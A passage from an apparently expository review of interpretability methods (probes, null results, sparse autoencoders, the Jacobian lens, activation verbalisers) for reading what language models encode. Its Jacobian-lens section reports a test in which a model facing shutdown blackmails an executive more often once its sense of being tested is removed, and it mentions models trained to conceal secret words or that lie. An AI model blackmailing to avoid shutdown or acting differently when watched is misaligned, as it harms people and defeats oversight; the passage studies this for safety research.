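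Even this conclusion could be wrong. The digits at layer 5 may be easy for a probe to read individually but hard for it to learn to add from a few hundred examples. Deeper layers might rearrange the digits into a form that is easier to add, without adding them. The experiment is therefore evidence against the probe doing the addition itself only if the probe can add any digits it can read.

One probe, a linear regression that treats the digits from 0 to 9 as points along a line, failed at every layer. Another, which placed the digits around a circle so that 9 comes next to 0, did as well as the MLP. The model apparently encodes digits in a roughly circular arrangement. If Sun and colleagues had used only the linear regression, they might have concluded that the activations contained no answer.

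### Present without being used

Even when a probe reads an answer instead of calculating it, the model may not use that answer. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) compared models whose training task required a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb, with models whose task did not. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Elazar and colleagues used controlled removal to distinguish information that a probe can decode from information that the model's behaviour depends on, as Sion describes it in *Before the Choice* (2026). If a researcher deletes the information about tense from the activations and the model's predictions stay the same, the model was not using that information for those predictions.

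A model might work out the ball's colour but not use it until somebody asks. Deleting the colour would then leave the model's continuation of the story unchanged, although it might change the reply to a later question. A removal test without that question can therefore show that the model isn't using the colour, but not that the colour is missing from its state.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of prediction by using an encoding probe to reconstruct the activation from a list of known properties. The probe uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. They leave out one group of properties at a time and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes.

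Measuring how much each property contributes to the reconstruction puts the properties on a common scale, which ordinary probe scores do not. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, each at its best layer, but the sounds contributed more to the reconstruction than the speakers did. Shen and colleagues trained a version of the model further to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still detect speech sounds in its top layers, but leaving the sounds out barely affected the reconstruction.

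The encoding probe can also separate properties that tend to occur together. In BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when the regression already had information about each word, so vocabulary alone does not account for the grammar that probes find there. The encoding probe is poorly suited to showing that an answer is missing, because a yes-or-no answer might make up a tiny share of an activation with 768 numbers and still be easy to read. Shen and colleagues point out that their method is observational and cannot show what the model does with a property.

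### The same answer 1,703 times

Villuri and colleagues found a much larger gap between what a probe could read and what the model answered. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all of the 1,200 conclusions and to another 503, all invalid, that were generated by fixed rules without a language model. Linear probes on its activations separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.968, where guessing would score 0.5.

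How much of the probes' success came from plausibility depended on the kind of invalid conclusion. When the invalid conclusion was a negation of the valid one, a probe scored 0.933 even when the model had not seen the premises. Role swaps are a better test, because the invalid conclusion has the same words as the valid one but exchanges who does what to whom. On these, a probe scored only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model must have related the conclusion to the premises, at least in part.

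If a model's answers carry no information, as here, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons. They compare the probe with the margin between the model's scores for "yes" and "no":

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Ranks valid above invalid | High | Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" |
| Concealment | Close to guessing | High | Access to the activations |
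| Absence | Close to guessing | Close to guessing | Neither |

The problem on the logic task was mostly miscalibration, since the margin already contained most of the information the probe could extract. Giving the model four worked examples raised its accuracy to about 81 per cent, almost exactly what moving the cut-off had achieved. The probe still outperformed the margin by 0.076, which suggests a little concealment. In a larger, 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the difference shrank to 0.008.

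A verdict seemed absent when the ant's paths were longer. The margin was close to guessing, and no linear probe at any layer did much better. Villuri and colleagues had 1,600 trials and had made sure that the proposed positions alone did not reveal the verdict. The same method had found a verdict when the paths were short, so it could detect one in this task. These checks make the failure more informative than a single poor score. But the best probe was still slightly above chance, and a different kind of probe might have done better.

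A further experiment shows why a probe needs to be compared with a baseline that doesn't use the activations. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and trained probes to predict which were correct. Ten visible features of the written answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. When independent judges decided which answers were right, these features beat the probes by 12 to 13 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. A probe that does well in such an experiment may be detecting only what a reader could see in the output.

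### The path not taken

Sion's own experiments come closer to a question that nobody asked. Sion gave Gemma-4-31B, a much larger Google model, a small network of labelled points with two routes through it, A and B, and rewards at the end. The prompt listed the connections one step at a time, and the only question was which route to take, although the connections also determine where the rejected route led. Sion recorded the model's activations just before it answered and trained a probe to identify, from six candidates, the point two steps along the route the model did not choose.

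Sion fixed the probe and the criterion for success in advance and opened the test data only once. The networks came in pairs that differed in the unchosen route, and a pair counted as a success only if the probe was right about both networks. Random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 36 (0.028). The probe scored 0.020 on 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the prompt's text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195.

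The probe's failure was no evidence that the model had discarded the losing route, because Sion found a fault in the probe. It had to match the activation to a representation of each point's label, and Sion had taken these representations out of context. As a result, the probe could not reliably identify even labels that appeared in the prompt. Other probes read the model's choice from its activations with at least 97 per cent accuracy.

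In a follow-up on development data, Sion represented each label by the activation at the place where the model had read it. The probe was now right about both networks in 69 per cent of pairs, but this result was no more conclusive than the earlier failure. Only two points were two steps away, one on each route, so a probe that recognised the point on the chosen route could name the other by elimination. Sion built a control that did this, and it scored 82 per cent, higher than the probe.

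The repaired test rules out elimination. Each route now forks, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end of the same length. Every network has a twin in which the two branches of the unchosen route are swapped, while the candidate points, the chosen route and the right choice stay the same. In one version, both candidate points appear in the prompt before the first line that differs between the twins. Activations depend only on the text up to that position, so they are identical in the two networks at those mentions, and Sion checked that they were. A decoder given only these activations and the model's choice has to name the same point for both twins. It can be right about at most one of them, so its average accuracy cannot exceed 0.5.

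The repaired test first scored 0.479, which is chance accuracy, but a positive control failed too. In the control, the probe had to identify the first point on the chosen route from twelve candidates. Sion had required 80 per cent accuracy and got 40, so the main result was inconclusive. With more data and a better layer, which Sion picked using only the control, accuracy on the control rose to 89 per cent. The probe could now also tell how the chosen route continued, with an accuracy of 0.756. For the unchosen route, its accuracy was 0.521 (p = 0.18). Chance alone would produce a result at least this good nearly one time in five.

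Accuracy on the unchosen route rose to 0.703 when the prompt was reordered so that the lines that differed between the twins came before the mentions of the candidates. The label activations then also differed between the twins, and the probe could combine them with the activation before the answer. Some information about the unchosen route was therefore readable in those prompts. Sion treats all results from the repaired test as exploratory, and they come from one model and one type of probe.

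Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found information in a model's activations about paths it did not take. They trained small models to write a path through a graph from a fixed start to a fixed goal. Each graph contained two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, with no intermediate points in common. They collected the activations from the prompt, before the model had written any of its path, and used a neural network to compress them into one of a limited set of codes. They also converted whole paths into codes. They then counted which codes occurred together to estimate how much information the activations carried about the correct path the model did not write.

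When the paths were short, models with ordinary next-word training carried 7.60 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. With longer paths, the ratio was 1.45, and the models solved 60 per cent of the networks, compared with 92 per cent when the paths were short. Elimination is unlikely to explain the extra information about the unused correct path, because knowing the chosen path rules out the same points for that path as for the decoy.

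This is compatible with Sion's result. In the study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, both paths were correct, so training favoured a state that kept both available, much like weighted alternatives. In Sion's networks, the rejected route was worse, and the model could answer without working out which of that route's branches led to the reward. The two studies also measured different things. The prompt determines all the paths, so an uncompressed state presumably does too, and the ratio reflects which paths remain prominent after compression. The ratio is also an average over many networks, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot interpret individual prompts.

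### What a null result needs

Sion calls the general problem the asymmetry between detection and absence. With the right controls, one probe at one layer can be enough to show that an activation carries readable information about an answer. Showing that the information is absent would require ruling out every reader at every layer and position. A failed probe is evidence only against an answer that this probe could have found, in this model and this kind of text. Measures of usable information make a claim of absence testable by specifying which readers are allowed, but the conclusion then applies only to those readers.

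A null result can still shift the odds, and statistical power determines how far. Suppose a researcher considers it equally likely that the state encodes an answer and that it does not. Write π for the power of the test, the probability that it detects the answer if the answer is there, and α for the probability of a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, after a null result:

P(encoded | null) = (1 − π) / [(1 − π) + (1 − α)]

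Sion considered a further test with about 600 groups of networks, but estimated its power at only 0.35 if the true accuracy was 0.02 above chance, and decided not to run it. With that power and a false-alarm rate of 0.025, a null result would have lowered the probability of such an effect from 50 per cent to 40 per cent. With a power of 0.95, the same result would have lowered it to about 5 per cent.

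The calculation also depends on the researcher knowing how often a probe would succeed by chance. Sion first planned to count a success whenever the probe was right about both twins, and assumed that a probe without any information would do this a quarter of the time. But the twins have different right answers, so a probe that always gives them different answers, assigned at random, is right about both half the time. In a simulation with such guesses, the planned test gave a false positive every time. Sion replaced it before recording any activations for the repaired test.

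A probe may detect one kind of signal and miss another, so a null result also needs a positive control that resembles the missing answer. In the ball example, stories that say "red" make a weak control, because the probe may only be finding traces of the word. The tomato story is better because the model has to infer the colour. If the probe finds red after the tomato story but no colour after the original story, at the same layer and position, the null result is some evidence that the model did not encode a colour there. Sion's control with the first point on the chosen route was an easier test, while the one with that route's continuation was closer to the target. Even with a close match, the probe could miss rejected options if the model encodes them differently from chosen ones.

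For that reason, researchers should try several kinds of probe before reporting a null result. Sun and colleagues' linear regression missed digits that the circular probe found. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers should report the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, because it is easy to score well on either alone. If simple probes fail and a more capable one succeeds, the answer is either entailed or encoded in a form that the simple probes cannot use. If all of them fail, the result supports "unsettled" only if the more capable ones have found entailed answers in a comparable control.

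The last requirement is a behavioural check, in which the researcher asks the model the question in a separate run. If its answers are correct and change with the facts in the text, the state settled the question, and the probes either missed an answer the model had computed or could not work out one that the state entailed. If its answers are wrong, the researcher should also look at the margin, because Qwen3-0.6B gave the same answer 1,703 times even though its margin ranked the conclusions well. Sion checked that Gemma could choose the better route, and it did in all 60 easier networks and 48 of 60 harder ones. This showed that Gemma could use the connections in the prompt, but not that it could say where the rejected route led.

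In the tasks with the ant and the two routes, the prompt fixes the answer, so a null result could at most show that the model had not computed it, not that the question was unsettled. To test whether a question is unsettled, a researcher needs one that the text leaves open, like the colour of the ball. The only labels available are then the model's own replies. The researcher could train a simple probe to predict from the story's activations which colour the model will name when asked later. If the probe fails on these stories but finds the colour in the tomato story, the model most likely settled on a colour only after the question.

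## What can extracted features show, and what do they miss?

A probe tests only for what its builder chose, so a researcher who wants to know what else a state contains would have to guess the right questions and collect labelled examples for each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a model's activations, avoids both steps. It learns a large set of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. If someone can work out what each feature stands for, the active ones should list the state's contents.

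A list of active features avoids one defect of probes. A colour probe must always return a colour, but an SAE can leave all its colour features inactive. How much we can conclude from that inactivity depends on where the features come from.

### From an activation to a list

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For each feature i, the encoder converts the activation h into a strength, which cannot be negative:

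f_i(h) = max(0, e_i · h + b_i)

The decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_i by its strength and adds up the results, along with a constant vector c, to reconstruct the activation:

ĥ = c + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + … + f_F(h)d_F

Training adjusts e, b, d and c to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i(h)‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. Many newer SAEs, called TopK SAEs, keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

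In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at each token.

Training produces directions without names, so to name a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and have a person or a language model describe what those texts have in common. This description is a hypothesis that needs testing on other texts. One feature was active on a misspelt variable name in a Python program. Templeton and colleagues found it active on similar slips in two other programming languages and on divisions by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose, and concluded that it represents errors in code. When they raised the feature's strength on a correct program, the model predicted an error message.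 When they made it strongly negative on a faulty program, the model predicted the output of a program without the fault.

Naming a feature after the examples that activate it most strongly can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to calling one feature "the Golden Gate Bridge feature", because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time the feature is active. Templeton and colleagues themselves report that it activates more weakly on other bridges and monuments. Weak activation is therefore poor evidence that a state encodes what the feature's name suggests.

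Features can still reveal answers that a model has worked out as a step toward another answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model an incomplete sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They found active features for Los Angeles and California, which the sentence does not mention, and switching these off made the model less likely to answer "Sacramento". The California feature would have been easy to overlook, since it was only the 97th strongest across the prompt. Templeton and colleagues picked it out by its effect on the answer, which can't be done when nobody has asked the model for an answer. They also call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

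### Sixty per cent of London

The best-known case of missing features comes from the same experiments. When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. Yet *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the largest SAE had features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. To search for a concept's feature, the researchers gave the model a phrase that named the concept and took the five features most active at the phrase's last token. The model described what each feature responded to, and a human rater judged whether any description identified the concept.

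In such a search, the model has just read the borough's name, so its state presumably identifies the borough even if the SAE has no feature for it. Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it occurs in the training text. Templeton and colleagues would expect to need about a billion working features to get one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Their largest SAE had about 12 million, not counting features that were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

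They concluded that the model has many more features than they had found. They also pointed out that it can combine broader features, since "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Both explanations apply to a question nobody has asked, such as whether a blue ball is still in the box in one particular story. That fact is far rarer than any London borough, so an SAE is unlikely to have a feature for it, but the model might still represent it by combining broader features.

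An SAE also leaves out part of each activation. The three SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 per cent was in the error, h − ĥ, which no feature describes. The error could easily contain a yes-or-no answer. A researcher who finds no relevant feature can train a probe on the error to check for one.

### Red without the "red" feature

A feature may be inactive even when its concept is present. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions an example from earlier work, in which a sparse autoencoder has one feature for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". The first feature may then be inactive on "lion". Researchers call this feature absorption.

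The loss explains why it happens. Suppose a model encodes red along a direction r and tomatoes along a direction t, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If a story calls the ball red, the activation is r. If the story compares the ball to a ripe tomato, the activation is r + t, because the model has inferred the colour. One possible SAE has separate features for r and t. Another has a feature for r and a combined feature with the direction (r + t)/√2, which also has length 1. Both reconstruct the two activations exactly:

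| Story | Activation | Separate features: strengths | Penalty | With combined feature: strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball | r | red 1 | λ | red 1 | λ |
| Ball like a ripe tomato | r + t | red 1, tomato 1 | 2λ | combined 1.41 | 1.41λ |

If tomatoes in the training text are nearly always red, training favours the SAE with the combined feature, because its penalty is smaller. Its "red" feature is inactive on the tomato story, although the activation contains just as much of r as before. A linear probe that measures the component along r finds red in both stories. The model has computed the colour, but a researcher who looks only at the feature named "red" misses it. Multiplying the combined feature's strength by its direction gives r + t, so the reconstruction still contains the colour.

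Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of absorption in their own SAEs, but they note that the available test may not suit the part of the model they studied.

### Same activations, different features

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs find a fixed set of features that belongs to the model. They trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same data in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed. An algorithm then paired each of the 32,768 features in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in both cases.

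Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the small model, about 35 per cent of each one's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Many unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

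Two researchers could therefore examine the same activation and disagree about whether it has a feature for some topic, only because their SAEs started from different random numbers. The overlap was greater for SAEs trained with a penalty on strength than for TopK SAEs, and it increased with longer training. But it shrank as SAEs grew, so building larger SAEs does not solve the problem.

An SAE's size also changes what its features stand for. In the experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE corresponded to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's performance, so it had missed something. Others could replace similar features it already had. They also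 trained SAEs on the feature directions of another SAE and found that features in a large SAE often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one. A larger SAE may therefore be more complete, but its features are not the basic units of the model's representation.

### Several descriptions at once

Defenders of SAEs can accept these results. A house may be three kilometres east and four kilometres north of the station, and also five kilometres away along a straight road. Both descriptions are true, and which is more useful depends on the traveller. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing an SAE's size to suit the task.

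Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this view in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds, and calculated how often each feature in one SAE had a counterpart in the other 95. The average was about 75 per cent, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model, the SAEs and the counting method were all different. Many features recurred in nearly every SAE, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

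The unstable features had little effect individually. Removing them harmed the model's next-word predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for their being active less often. Fragments of words were mentioned in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones. But the unstable features of different SAEs lay in much the same region of the space of possible activations, even though they pointed in different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues also built more stable SAEs by pooling features from several seeds and starting from those that recurred most, with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

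This partly answers the problem of seeds, since two SAEs can accurately describe the same region with different features. It helps less in deciding whether a state encodes red, because the feature named "red" may not be reproducible even if the region is. A feature is better evidence if it recurs across seeds and changing it has the same effect each time. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting how many matched pairs of features pass a test of their effect on the output, alongside how many point in similar directions. In DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

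### What the encoder adds

When a feature is active, the encoder may have computed the answer itself, as a probe can. In the earlier example with two numbers, a and b, each either +1 or −1, a linear reader gets no information about whether they match. An SAE could have one feature for each of the four possible pairs. Every state would activate one of these features with a strength of √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Separate features for the values of a and b would activate two at a time with a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. The penalty therefore favours the features for pairs. A linear reader can now get the full bit by adding the strengths of the features for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). A researcher might say that the state encodes whether the numbers match, although the model never compared them.

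Gerasimov and colleagues cite an earlier study in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on transformers with random weights still produced features with plausible automatic descriptions. Those transformers had learned nothing, so an SAE trained on one is a useful control for claims about what a trained model has learned.

A linear probe may do better on an SAE's features than on the activation itself, because the encoder has already combined some of the activation's numbers. But by the data processing inequality, the features cannot carry more information than the activation, and they lose whatever the reconstruction leaves out. A researcher who already has a question and enough labelled examples therefore has good reason to start with a probe on the activation. An SAE is more useful for discovering questions that nobody had thought of.

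### Words the model could say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found another way to list a state's contents without naming a question. They calculated a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary, using a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is an activation at layer ℓ and position t, and the output is the final activation at the same position or a later one, t′:

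J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, so effects specific to one context tend to cancel out. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ) and applying the model's readout gives every token a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors formed by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It resembles an SAE in which every feature is already labelled with a word. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, a later Anthropic model, the J-space accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

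To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped one for another. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the predicted answer for 70 per cent of 50 similar prompts.

Another direction for the same concept might have worked equally well, so Gurnee and colleagues built representations of the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied them. They split each representation into a part inside the J-space, with roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted for 61 per cent of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so for 28 per cent. When they swapped the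 remainder and held the concept's J-space part fixed, the rate fell to 6 per cent.

Some of this advantage is expected, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on what the model writes. It is more surprising that the same directions also represent intermediate steps the model never writes down.

The lens can also show whether a model treats a situation as a test. In one scenario, an AI assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down, and finds emails it could use to blackmail him. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was still reading. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for these and similar words. The share of responses in which the model described the scenario as a test in its reasoning fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. The model had assessed the scenario without being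 asked to, and its behaviour partly depended on that assessment.

However, a word in the lens is not necessarily an answer. When the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list, the lens showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". When it silently counted a line of 40 characters, the lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43 and "fifty". The other numbers could be weighted alternatives, or their directions could happen to resemble the one for forty.

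In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a mathematical blend of two countries. In the early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it was usually close to one country or the other. At least with artificial input of this kind, a researcher who reads only the later layers could therefore find a single answer where the earlier layers held a mixture.

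### In use, but not in words

Some information affects what a model writes without entering the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same passage twice, once after asking it to predict the next word and once after asking when the events took place. "Past" appeared in the lens only after the question about when the events took place, although the model also had to recognise the past tense to predict the next word, and its prediction fit that tense. Because the questions came before the passage, the two readings come from different states, but the model must have encoded the tense in both.

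A test of line length gave a similar result. When the model continued a passage with lines of a regular length, it broke its own lines in about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens, and replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same replacement changed this answer to 65. They found this pattern across eleven passages.

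While the model continues the passage, it computes the line length, but the lens does not show it. When the model is asked about the line length, that information enters the J-space, where the model can report it. So a model may have settled a question even when the lens shows no answer, and an answer the model reports when asked may not have been in a reportable form beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

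The lens also gives little readable output in the first third of the model's layers, and it can show a concept only if there is a single token for it. It returns words without the relations between them, so a reading of "red", "ball" and "table" would not show whether the ball or the table is red.

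## Can a second model read the answer out of an activation?

Probes need a question and labelled examples in advance, and sparse features may not cover the question that matters. A verbaliser seems to avoid both problems. It is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in plain English. A researcher can run the target model (the one under study) on the story about the ball, save the activation at the final full stop, and ask a month later what colour the ball is, whether the person is angry, or whether the model took the story for a test. Only the verbaliser receives the question, so the question cannot change the activation.

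However, the answer comes from the second model, which has many layers and a lot of knowledge of its own, and which usually produces an answer whatever the activation contains.

### Three designs

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, made the verbaliser from a copy of the target, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They inserted activations from the target's layer 15 at the bottom of the copy, followed by a question, so that the copy could use all its layers to process them. For training, they put an instruction such as "imagine you are a pirate" before a user's message, and had another model write questions and answers about how the target would behave. They often withheld the instruction's activations, so the verbaliser had to infer the instruction from the activations of the message. On factual questions, such as which sport an athlete plays, the verbaliser beat linear probes by 32.2 percentage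 points. On identifying hidden instructions, it beat GPT-4, which saw the user's message and the target's reply, by 10.8 points.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained the same kind of verbaliser on about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions from LatentQA. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive, and the rest asked for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. An activation oracle doesn't replace its own vector with the target's activation v. It adds v to its own vector h at a placeholder token, after rescaling v to the same length:

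h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles mainly on models that conceal something. One test, a version of the game Taboo, used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle, which had been trained only on activations from the original model, named the word in 21 per cent of cases. For the best earlier interpretability method, the figure was 4 per cent.

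A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one model turns an activation from a target model into a few short paragraphs, and a second, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into an activation. The first model receives the activation in place of a token at its bottom layer. The reconstructor consists of the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a final linear step. Both models first learn from Claude's summaries of the text that led up to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor closely reproduce the original activation.

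The main score measures how much of the activations' variance the reconstruction explains. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether a reader could answer questions from the descriptions alone. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent during reinforcement learning.

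### Why a verbaliser nearly always answers

LatentQA and activation oracles learn from questions that come with answers. Training penalises the verbaliser by −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the correct answer. The average penalty is lowest when its probabilities match how often each answer is correct, given the activation h and the question:

q(answer | h, question) = P(answer | h, question)

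If h contains no information about the ball's colour, the right-hand side reduces to P(answer | question), the frequency of each colour in the training examples. Suppose red is the answer 40 per cent of the time and no other colour exceeds 20 per cent. A verbaliser that outputs its most probable answer will then call the ball red after every story that leaves the colour open. "The state does not represent a colour" never occurs among the training answers, so its probability stays close to zero. People who had to describe an imagined person's clothes behaved similarly.

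LatentQA may make this worse. According to Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, its questions are often about details of a complicated prompt that are hard to recover from the activations, which may reward guessing. They replaced it with questions about the target's own written reasoning. A separate model split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. This change alone raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance.

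### Where "red" could come from

Suppose the verbaliser receives the activation from the end of the original story, which doesn't give the ball's colour, and answers "red". The target may have filled in red while reading, in which case the activation already contained the answer. The verbaliser may instead have recovered some of the surrounding text from the activation and answered from that, a shortcut researchers call text inversion. If the room in the story had red curtains, for example, the colour might come from there. Or the verbaliser may expect balls in general to be red.

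| Source of "red" | Control | What to expect if this is the source |
|---|---|---|
| The verbaliser's expectations | Ask the same question with no activation, or with one from a story about a different object | It still answers "red" |
| The surrounding text | Give the text to a copy of the verbaliser that gets no activations | The copy answers "red" just as often |
| The target's state | Keep the text the same and change what the target has encoded, for instance by removing the direction for red | The answer changes too |

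The controls work best together. A model that reads only the story may also answer "red" by default, so a match in the second row shows that the answer came from the text only if the first row has ruled out expectations. In the tomato story, a copy that reads the text will infer red, but the target may infer it too, so the match shows only that the activation wasn't needed to get the answer.

Some tests have already shown a verbaliser answering from expectation. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen models arithmetic problems and asked the oracle which number the target was about to output. The oracle repeatedly answered "the number 10" and "value of 12", whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. They note that the correct number might still have ranked high among the oracle's less probable answers, which they did not check. In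 another experiment, they questioned an oracle about politically sensitive topics on which the target was known to lie. The oracle's answers were as good or better without any activations as with them. The oracle is itself a modified Qwen model, so it already contained the facts.

### The baseline that reads the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied the second control to six kinds of fact that earlier work had used to score verbalisers, including countries' currencies and athletes' sports. The baseline was the same language model, given the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and a verbaliser trained on LatentQA both got 64 per cent right on average. With Ministral 8B, the baseline got 68 per cent and the verbaliser 61.

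LatentQA's large lead over linear probes on such facts is therefore little evidence that the activations encode them. A verbaliser that recovers the words "United States" from an activation can supply the dollar from its own training, whereas a linear probe can get the currency only from the activation or from country–currency pairings in its training examples.

Li and colleagues also showed that recovering the text from an activation and answering from that text can work. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild text from activations, then gave its imperfect reconstructions to a language model that was never given an activation. This language model scored higher than the verbaliser on four of the six kinds of fact. It did worse on athletes' positions and sports, so those activations may contain something useful beyond the recovered words. The experiment does not prove that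 verbalisers answer from recovered text, but a benchmark cannot show whether they do if reading the answer directly from the activation would give the same score.

Separating the routes requires a target that has information the verbaliser lacks. Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people, then gave them prompts that contained only a name. According to Karvonen and colleagues, verbalisers trained on LatentQA did slightly better than chance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues also found that when the verbaliser had information the target lacked, it used that information to make up answers.

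Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, sport, board game and so on. The target was given only "My name is" and the name. Activation oracles for open models named the right attribute about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent.

The scores may be low because the oracle missed the favourite food, or because the target did not retrieve it from its weights while reading a name. The open models answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions correctly, so they had learned the facts, but they may retrieve them only when asked. Their accuracy fell almost to chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations may not encode the facts robustly.

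The same doubt affects a test by Jakkli and colleagues. They wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one with a quantity missing, and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", in the target's reasoning. They then forced the target to produce these phrases while it worked on the incomplete problem, so the words were identical but the underlying states differed. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both states in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing. These false alarms are errors, but the identical answers are harder to interpret, because nobody established that the activations at those phrases encoded the missing quantity.

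### Descriptions with invented details

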